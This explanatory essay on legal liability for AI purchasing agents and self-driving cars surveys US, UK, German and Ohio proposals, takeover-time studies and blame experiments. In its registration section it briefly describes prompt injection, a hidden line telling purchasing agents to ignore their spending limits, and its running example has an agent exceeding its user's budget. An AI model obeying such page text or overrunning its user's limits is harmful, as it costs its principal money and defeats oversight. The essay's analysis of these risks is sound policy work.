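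An objective standard would help Omar recover his money, but it could treat a careless company as if it had lied. That seems acceptable in a claim for compensation but much less so in a criminal trial, where a fraud conviction should require that a human intended the fraud.

Other researchers want to build legal duties into the software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using the duties of agency law to guide how developers train agents, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents designed to obey the law. An agent that refused illegal orders could prevent serious harm, but it would not have helped Omar, because signing an expensive contract is legal.

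This approach is also limited geographically. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it relies heavily on common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and leaves out civil law and other systems. A case in France, which uses civil law, would need a different analysis.

### The agent as a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let injured people sue an AI developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

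1. The developer designed the system carelessly.
2. It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer had been.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover Omar's loss, which the EU's revised product rules would not. To win a design claim, he would normally have to prove that the firm could reasonably have designed the agent differently. He could point out that a few lines of ordinary code could have added up a contract's full value and asked for approval above the limit. This would be much easier than explaining why the model misread the page.

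The software firm could not defend itself by saying that nobody had designed the agent to sign year-long contracts, because the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear". If the firm had advertised that its agent never exceeds the customer's budget, the customer's simplest claim would be that the firm broke that promise. The firm might blame the supplier for the deception, but a court could easily find that the firm should have planned for misleading pages, since agents encounter them all the time.

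If Omar's shop is a corporation, a court might still decide that it cannot sue. The bill describes liability for harm to a "business or consumer" and counts companies as potential claimants, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

The rules for deployers could also hurt Omar. A business that merely uses a licensed AI system is generally not liable under the bill. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the deployer may be liable in its place. This protects a wholesaler whose website the agent damaged, but Omar could end up paying for a bankrupt firm's design mistake. His right to reclaim the money from the firm would by then be worth little.

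Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific objection is that an agent's behavior depends on the user's instructions, the accounts it can reach and the websites it visits. A developer controls none of these and might have to pay for decisions it never saw.

The bill partly addresses this by making a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The original developer is then not strictly liable for harm caused solely by the modification. But these rules don't cover carelessness. If Omar gave the agent a card with no limit and the agent then harmed somebody else, he would have neither modified nor intentionally misused it. The victim would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill largely leaves in place.

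The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions the bill's fairness because it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, supports the bill. It argues in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that victims of AI should be able to go before a jury, as they can with any other product. Its members would earn fees from such cases, but that does not make the comparison wrong.

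Two later drafts vary the idea. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Omar would then owe a duty of his own. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that agents cause, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). That would help the wholesaler more clearly than Omar, who is the agent's user.

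### The owner or user answers

Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and serving as company directors, and void any attempt to hold them liable. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States. The bill takes almost the opposite approach to the state clauses that name driving software as the operator.

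The main rule holds "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm from an AI system, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm.

Omar directed the agent, so he would bear the loss first. This would help victims. If his agent had harmed the wholesaler, for example, the wholesaler could sue him without working out which company had written which part of the software. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, prepared for Ohio's legislators, summarises the bill as holding users liable for harm that AI systems cause.

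The bill could therefore make a shopkeeper pay for a fault he could not have found. Its defenders can reply that he could sue the developer over the defect, and that the definition of an owner is wide enough to include the software firm. The bill also leaves unclear whether users would be liable regardless of how careful they had been. Under a separate section, owners who fail to supervise an AI system adequately may be negligent, a provision that would be unnecessary if they were liable regardless of care. Legislators could remove the doubt by choosing one standard.

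Opponents have focused on the economy. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* predicts that sweeping liability would drive investment to states with lighter rules. This objection is weaker, since Ohio's businesses would still have customers to serve and the bill would burden developers less than the AI LEAD Act would.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries without any such statute, treating them as an expression of Google's own business (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The court rejected the defense that users could check the summaries themselves. Google ran the system and published its output, so there was one obvious company to hold responsible. When a customer like Omar gives the instructions and a firm supplies the software, the same reasoning could make either of them liable.

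The Ohio bill also covers developers that try to avoid paying damages by putting an agent in a subsidiary with almost no money. It would let claimants hold the parent company liable if they showed, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary.

### Legal personality

A company can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name. Legislators could give an AI agent a similar status, and the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility in a discussion paper on 31 July 2025. PPC Land reports that the paper warns of "liability gaps". An AI agent with this status could fill such a gap if it had assets.

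The Commission did not recommend giving AI legal personality. Its paper aims to encourage discussion and proposes no reforms, as Whittaker explains in *Should AI be given legal personality?* The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that the pace of development made it worth discussing (Legal Cheek, 2025). It also saw a need for some way to punish an AI system that committed a crime, according to Legal Futures.

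If Omar's agent were a legal person, it might sign the contract in its own name. The supplier would then claim against the agent, and Omar might owe nothing beyond his $5,000. But an agent with $10,000 in its account could not pay for twelve deliveries, so the supplier would lose most of the money while the software firm kept its subscription fees. The Commission lists separating developers from their systems' liabilities as a possible benefit, because they might innovate more. For the supplier, the agent would work like the underfunded subsidiaries that Ohio's bill tries to prevent.

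Shruti Rajagopalan makes a more fundamental objection to legal personality for AI agents in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts by itself, sometimes with no identifiable human behind it. Supporters of personality could answer that the law could require every agent to have a human officer and a minimum fund. That would meet the objection, but the accountability would then come from the officer and the fund, and legislators could require both without making the agent a person.

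In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an AI system's legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns the system's conduct and intent to people or institutions. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This goes further than Ayres and Balkin's objective standards and might let Omar sue the supplier for fraud even if an AI agent had written the page.

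### Registration and insurance

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate agents without making them legal persons. Companies offering agents that act for users on large online platforms would have to register with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission. The June draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers. An agent could not act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations, and the provider could not remove that duty through its terms of service. The agent would also have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request.

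The bill is partly about loyalty. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a shopper who uses Amazon's Alexa to buy things on Amazon. Under the bill, Amazon would have to make Alexa put the shopper's interests before Amazon's own. Under American agency law, a human agent owes the principal the same kind of loyalty.

If the supplier sold through a platform of that size, the $60,000 contract would clearly breach Omar's instructions. The records would show what the agent had read before accepting, and he could file an FTC complaint. But the FTC could hold the provider responsible for its agent's violations only if they formed "a pattern or practice", or if the provider had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. One bad purchase might lead to no penalty. If the supplier sold only through its own small website, the bill would not apply.

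A larger omission, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), is that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. It also warns about prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a page as an instruction. A dishonest supplier could hide a line telling purchasing agents to ignore their spending limits, and Omar would never see it.

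If insurance were compulsory and the agent's insurer had to pay first, as a self-driving car's insurer does in Britain, an honest supplier would have its money while Omar and the software firm argued about fault. Insurers might also charge less for agents with a spending check, which would give the firm a reason to add one. Premiums would be hard to set, because insurers have over a century of claims against drivers but very few against purchasing agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research into combining different approaches to liability, which seems sensible while there are so few claims to learn from.

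### Status of the proposals

Legislators have enacted none of these proposals, and several are only drafts.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act | The provider, to the FTC | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and now in the Senate Commerce Committee |
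| Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents | Operators and developers, under civil and criminal law | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The developer, to third parties | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Ohio HB 469 | The owner or user | In a House committee in April 2026, after hearings in late 2025 |
| Law Commission discussion paper | Possibly the AI system | Published in July 2025 with no proposals for reform |

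The hacking bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Its sponsors are Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing the day before, a position at odds with much of his party and the White House.

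The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that this approach would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy the harm. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents define how careful a developer must be. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, the federal bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

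For now, Omar's dispute with the software firm would depend largely on the terms he accepted when he subscribed. Software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, which might be a few hundred dollars against a loss of $55,000. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to negotiate liability in their contracts with agent suppliers and to give agents as little access as possible. A large retailer could insist on better terms, but a single shop would probably have to accept the standard ones. The AI LEAD Act would stop developers from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

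## Where the definitions leave nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Omar chose his software firm and could have read its terms. A pedestrian hit by a car has no contract with the company whose software was driving it, so her legal position depends entirely on the roles the law assigns to other people.

Suppose a car that is driving itself runs a red light and breaks the leg of Ruth, who is crossing on green. This could happen in three ways. The car might give the person at the wheel no warning. It might ask them to take over, and they might ignore the request until the time to respond runs out. Or there might be nobody aboard.

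The table shows whom the authorities could pursue for the driving itself. The British row assumes that the government has authorised the car and that the user-in-charge's immunity, planned for 2027, is in force.

| Rules | No warning | Takeover request ignored | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, test car | Test driver | Test driver | Needs a different permit |
| California, robotaxi | Nobody | The car makes no such request | Nobody |
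| Texas | Level 3: nobody named. Levels 4 and 5: owner or authorisation holder | Level 3: nobody named | Owner or authorisation holder |
| Tennessee | Level 3: person at the wheel. Levels 4 and 5: nobody | Level 3: person at the wheel | Nobody |
| Great Britain | Nobody | User-in-charge, unless the car coped unsafely | Nobody, if a licensed operator oversees the journey |
| Germany | Driver, if they should have noticed a problem | Driver | Technical supervisor, but only for their own mistake |

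In Germany, the charge would be negligently causing bodily harm, which could also apply to a careless engineer, as general offences could in the United States.

Whether anybody was aboard matters much less to the people who owe Ruth money or answer to a regulator.

| Rules | Who pays Ruth | Who answers to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California, test car | The company, as the test driver's employer or for a defect | Manufacturer, to the state's motor vehicle department |
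| California, robotaxi | The company, if Ruth proves negligence or a defect | Manufacturer, to the same department |
| Texas | Whoever she can prove was negligent or made a defective product | Authorisation holder, if the service is commercial |
| Tennessee | Level 3: person at the wheel. Levels 4 and 5: manufacturer, if she proves a defect | Manufacturer, to the federal safety agency |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | Self-driving entity, and the licensed operator if nobody is aboard |
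| Germany | The holder's insurer, without proof of fault | Manufacturer, and the holder for its own duties |

The rules can fail in four ways:

1. Nobody answers for the harm.
2. The person who answers is a nominal human, who holds a legal role over the car but has little real ability to change what it does.
3. The right company answers, but the sanction is too weak to affect how its cars drive.
4. Several parties share responsibility, and each can point to another.

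### When nobody answers

Most of the cells marked "nobody" are not accountability gaps. In Britain, if the car gives no warning, nobody will be prosecuted for running the light, but the insurer compensates Ruth in the driver's place, and the self-driving entity risks a fine or the loss of its authorisation.

Texas law has a gap if the level 3 car runs the light and misses Ruth, because nobody would get the ticket. Tennessee's gap is more practical. Ruth would still have a product liability claim under the Tennessee Code, but like the Nashville cyclist's, it could cost more to prove than it is worth.

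Britain has closed two less obvious gaps. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, a person who sends out a car with nobody able to drive it and no licensed operator faces up to five years in prison if the car seriously injures someone. They have a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the journey lacked oversight. The Act also covers anyone who unlawfully interferes with a traffic light and so causes a self-driving car to commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years, but this offence does not extend to Scotland.

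### How long people need to take over

Several of the rules make the person at the wheel responsible for the red light. Whether this is fair depends partly on what people can do in the time they have. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the takeover request, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

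The longest times do not show that people were unable to act sooner, because drivers generally take longer when they have more time. The 19.79-second figure came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Other differences are more worrying. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. In a handful of studies, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers, and people acted 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request.

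Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers watching the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

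Among the examples Liang and colleagues give, the slowest group was older drivers who had been reading. They took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds, so the 10 seconds in the UN rule for lane-keeping systems would be enough for most people to start acting. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered 10 seconds adequate and another that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. But takeover times are skewed, with a few people needing much longer than average, so any fixed limit will be too short for some drivers who are doing their best.

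On this evidence, a person who ignores a clear request for more than 10 seconds is usually not a nominal human, so Britain and Germany can reasonably expose them to prosecution. The same reasoning does not extend to a person who gets no warning, or one as late as Rafaela Vasquez got in Tempe. Her car's alert left her less than a third of the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies.

A driver who takes over quickly may still drive badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of level 3 cars, notes that fast responses can come with abrupt braking, smaller safety margins and swerving. This supports the British rule that protects someone who takes over and drives reasonably.

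A longer limit would not solve everything, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer. This makes sense as engineering but would be awkward as criminal law, because two people who reacted equally slowly could have different deadlines. A legal minimum that the car could extend based on its prediction would avoid the worst of this inconsistency.

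### How long people can keep watching

California's test driver has a harder job than the occupant of a level 3 car, because the driver must notice the red light without being asked to take over. Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers watched for hazards that a simulated automated car could not detect, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. The drivers detected at best about 88 percent of the hazards in the first 10 minutes, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes.

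Participants in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) also watched a simulated road for 40 minutes. They missed more hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on, and they described monitoring as demanding and stressful.

Some researchers doubt how much the laboratory results on vigilance mean. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, discusses Hancock's argument that experimenters cause the decline in vigilance by making people do an artificial monitoring task. The review counters that similar lapses occur in surveillance and military monitoring. The simulator study *Mind the road* found no overall effect of time on how quickly people responded to hazards, although responses slowed slightly during automated driving and stayed steady during manual driving. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell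 and colleagues studied vigilance on real roads because nobody had yet shown that the usual detection task measured it accurately there.

The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but the problem is unlikely to disappear outside the laboratory. A test driver may go weeks without seeing a real emergency, so they have less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees hazards every few minutes. This does not excuse a driver who starts a television show before leaving the garage, but a company that relies on one person's attention for a whole shift should expect that person to miss something.

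Remote supervisors need not watch constantly, but they may have little to decide when the system alerts them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A support system gave some participants six options and others four, two or one, though anyone could reject them all. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they did.

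People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with a choice, and people with two options felt as responsible as people with six. Those with one option also chose correctly more often in the earlier rounds, because the system always kept the right answer available. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

When a stopped shuttle proposes a single manoeuvre, Germany's technical supervisor is in a similar position to the person with one option in the experiment. The supervisor can legally refuse, but the experiment suggests that supervisors might seldom do so. This result is only suggestive, because the participants were not trained supervisors and no real drone could crash. Their feelings of responsibility also don't determine how responsible they were. Still, Faas and colleagues argue persuasively that a choice between approving and doing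 nothing should not satisfy rules on human oversight such as those in the EU's AI Act. If the only benefit comes from removing the human's choice, the human seems to add nothing except someone to blame.

### Whom people blame

Jurors, judges and prosecutors have to decide how much to blame the human for a crash. Awad, Levine and co-authors (2020) tested how ordinary Americans assign blame in imaginary crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to correct the primary driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

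In the first of the five studies, with 786 participants, a machine driver scored 68 out of 100 for blame when another machine supervised it and 57 when a human did. The human in these shared cars got about 17 points more blame than the machine. In the last study, which used realistic newspaper reports and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, the human got only 2.6 points more. Most groups of the population still blamed the human more, but a difference that small could easily disappear under the evidence in a real trial.

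Awad and Levine conclude that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when both human and machine have failed, and that federal safety rules are a better way to set standards. The Florida verdict in Benavides partly fits their conclusion, since the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages, which suggests that jurors do not overlook companies.

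Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked a question closer to Ruth's accident. They described to 250 people a car that suddenly demanded that its driver take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in some versions, and looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in others.

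Participants understood that the distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but did not blame them any less. On a 100-point scale, they rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. Whether the driver had chosen to read the news or had daydreamed made no clear difference. Blaming the news reader this much is defensible, because that driver chose to be less able to react. Blaming the daydreamer as much is much harder to defend, because the monitoring experiments predict such lapses.

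Later work suggests that supervision attracts the blame. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 321 UK residents and then a representative sample of 1,042 about driving and air traffic control. People generally blamed the human less than the AI. The exception was a level 3 arrangement, the "AI trainee" model, where they blamed the human more.

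*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference in three studies with 628 participants. The humans and machines in these studies acted independently, and blame went to whichever had broken the rules. The results are compatible if people think a supervisor has accepted responsibility for the machine's mistakes. That is reasonable if the supervisor had the time and means to correct them, but participants seem to apply it to supervisors who had neither.

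A person can still be blamed when the software does all the driving. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey paper, cites research in which people held occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm. British law would not punish such an occupant, but an American jury dividing fault might assign them a share.

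### When several parties share the fault

A jury cannot assign fault to software, because software is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the blame goes when jurors cannot assign it to the AI. In their study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in incidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a firm's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself, then divided it again without the AI.

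About 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, jurors shifted some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than passing it all to the company as an employee's share would be. Many of those jurors scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers, the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase.

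One juror first assigned 10 percent of the responsibility to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell although nothing else about the case had changed. If the loss was $100,000 and the user has no money, the victim can collect the following amounts from the company.

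| Division of fault | Each defendant owes only its own share | Any defendant can owe the whole award |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes over the AI's 15 percent | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| The juror's actual answer | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the few American jurisdictions that still bar any claimant who was even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing in either case. These were volunteers with no real victim to consider, and none of the accidents involved a car. Still, Ruth would face the same danger in Tennessee. The owner can say that the software was driving, the manufacturer that the owner never cleaned the cameras, and both that she stepped out without looking.

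An employer is generally liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45, which took the employer over the threshold at which it could owe the whole award. Treating software like an employee would help an injured person in the same way, and would keep the software's share from shifting to anyone else. It would also remove companies' incentive to avoid liability by replacing staff with software.

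The other rule, which Nguyen and colleagues prefer, would make a company that deploys AI carelessly liable for the whole award, and the company would then have to recover what it could from the others. One objection is that jurors who knew this might change their findings to spare a company that was only slightly at fault. In the experiment, jurors who were shown the financial consequences rarely did so.

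Shared responsibility is not always a failure. In California, a test driver and the manufacturer can both be held responsible for running the same red light, and neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

### When the sanction is too weak

Even when the law holds the right company responsible, the company may still have little reason to change. If a robotaxi hit Ruth in San Francisco and broke her leg, that injury alone might not be enough for the motor vehicle department to act against the company's permit.

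Compensation can be a weak sanction too. Strict liability works well when a robotaxi company owns the car, because the company can fix the software and its premiums rise if the software drives badly. When a private person owns the car, the claim first falls on the insurance of someone who cannot fix the software. The manufacturer pays only if the insurer recovers the money from it, which German insurers often fail to do. Ruth would be no worse off, but other pedestrians might be, because the manufacturer has less reason to improve the software. Requiring manufacturers to give insurers the driving data would probably do more to solve this problem than increasing the victim's compensation.

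### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004, before any of these laws existed, in a paper on machines that learn from experience. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. But the maker of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do, and the operator may be unable to intervene. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

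Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a technical system and so protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Matthias worried that no one would deserve the blame, but Elish observed that somebody usually gets it anyway. The blame experiments support her, at least for supervisors.

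Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the responsibility gap" is really four problems. All four could arise from Ruth's accident:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame or punishment. The British occupant who got no warning is innocent, and perhaps no engineer was careless either.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain their part in what happened. The occupant cannot tell Ruth why the car ignored the light.
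- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from the authorities. A regulator that approved the car might not understand its software well enough to justify the decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm in the first place. Each engineer may assume that somebody else has tested red lights.

As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement, including the people and institutions, so that it stays under meaningful human control. This requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and accept their own responsibility for it. Somebody who is in charge only in name does not meet this condition, because a title does not give them understanding or power.

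Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that covers much more than punishing a person who had full control. We can demand an explanation, criticise, insist on repairs or expect somebody to do better in future. Some of these responses can be directed at machines. If Ruth cannot blame the occupant, she can still demand that the manufacturer explain and correct what went wrong.

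This is a good answer to the claim that learning machines make responsibility impossible. Matthias's argument is also weaker for cars than it sounds, because a manufacturer can know its software will make mistakes without predicting each one. The company can test the car, limit where it drives and withdraw it when something goes wrong. Uber's engineers did not foresee the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, but they chose to delay emergency braking, and people could fairly ask them why. Matthias's argument has more force for software agents that do things nobody thought to test.

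Tigard is less convincing about what happens in practice. Ruth could demand an explanation, but in Tennessee nobody named in the clause on drivers would have to give her one unless she sued. And because the practice he describes is flexible enough to find a target for every harm, people may blame whoever is closest, who will sometimes be the wrong person.

Many lawyers would say that the philosophers are asking for too much, because courts and legislatures have long made people pay without deciding whether they deserved blame. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should be liable for injuries from defective products because they can insure against them and spread the cost among their customers. Nguyen and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to most companies that train or deploy AI. Under British or German law, an insurer would pay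 Ruth's hospital bill without her having to prove that anyone was culpable.

The lawyers are right about compensation if the car is insured, up to the policy's limits. In the United States, where Ruth usually has to prove fault or a defect, they are mostly describing a reform that legislatures have not made. Strict liability does nothing about the culpability gap, and it may widen the active responsibility gap if a company starts to treat injuries as a predictable expense.

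The culpability gap may not need closing, though. Punishing someone when nobody was careless would be unjust. When somebody was careless, the problem is usually getting the evidence, which is in the company's test records. An insurer that pays promptly has no need to look for it, and a prosecutor who can already charge the person behind the wheel may not look either. The public knows how Herzberg died mainly because federal investigators, who had no power to assign blame, published what they found. Ruth would learn more about the red light from an investigation like that than from a trial of whoever was in the car.
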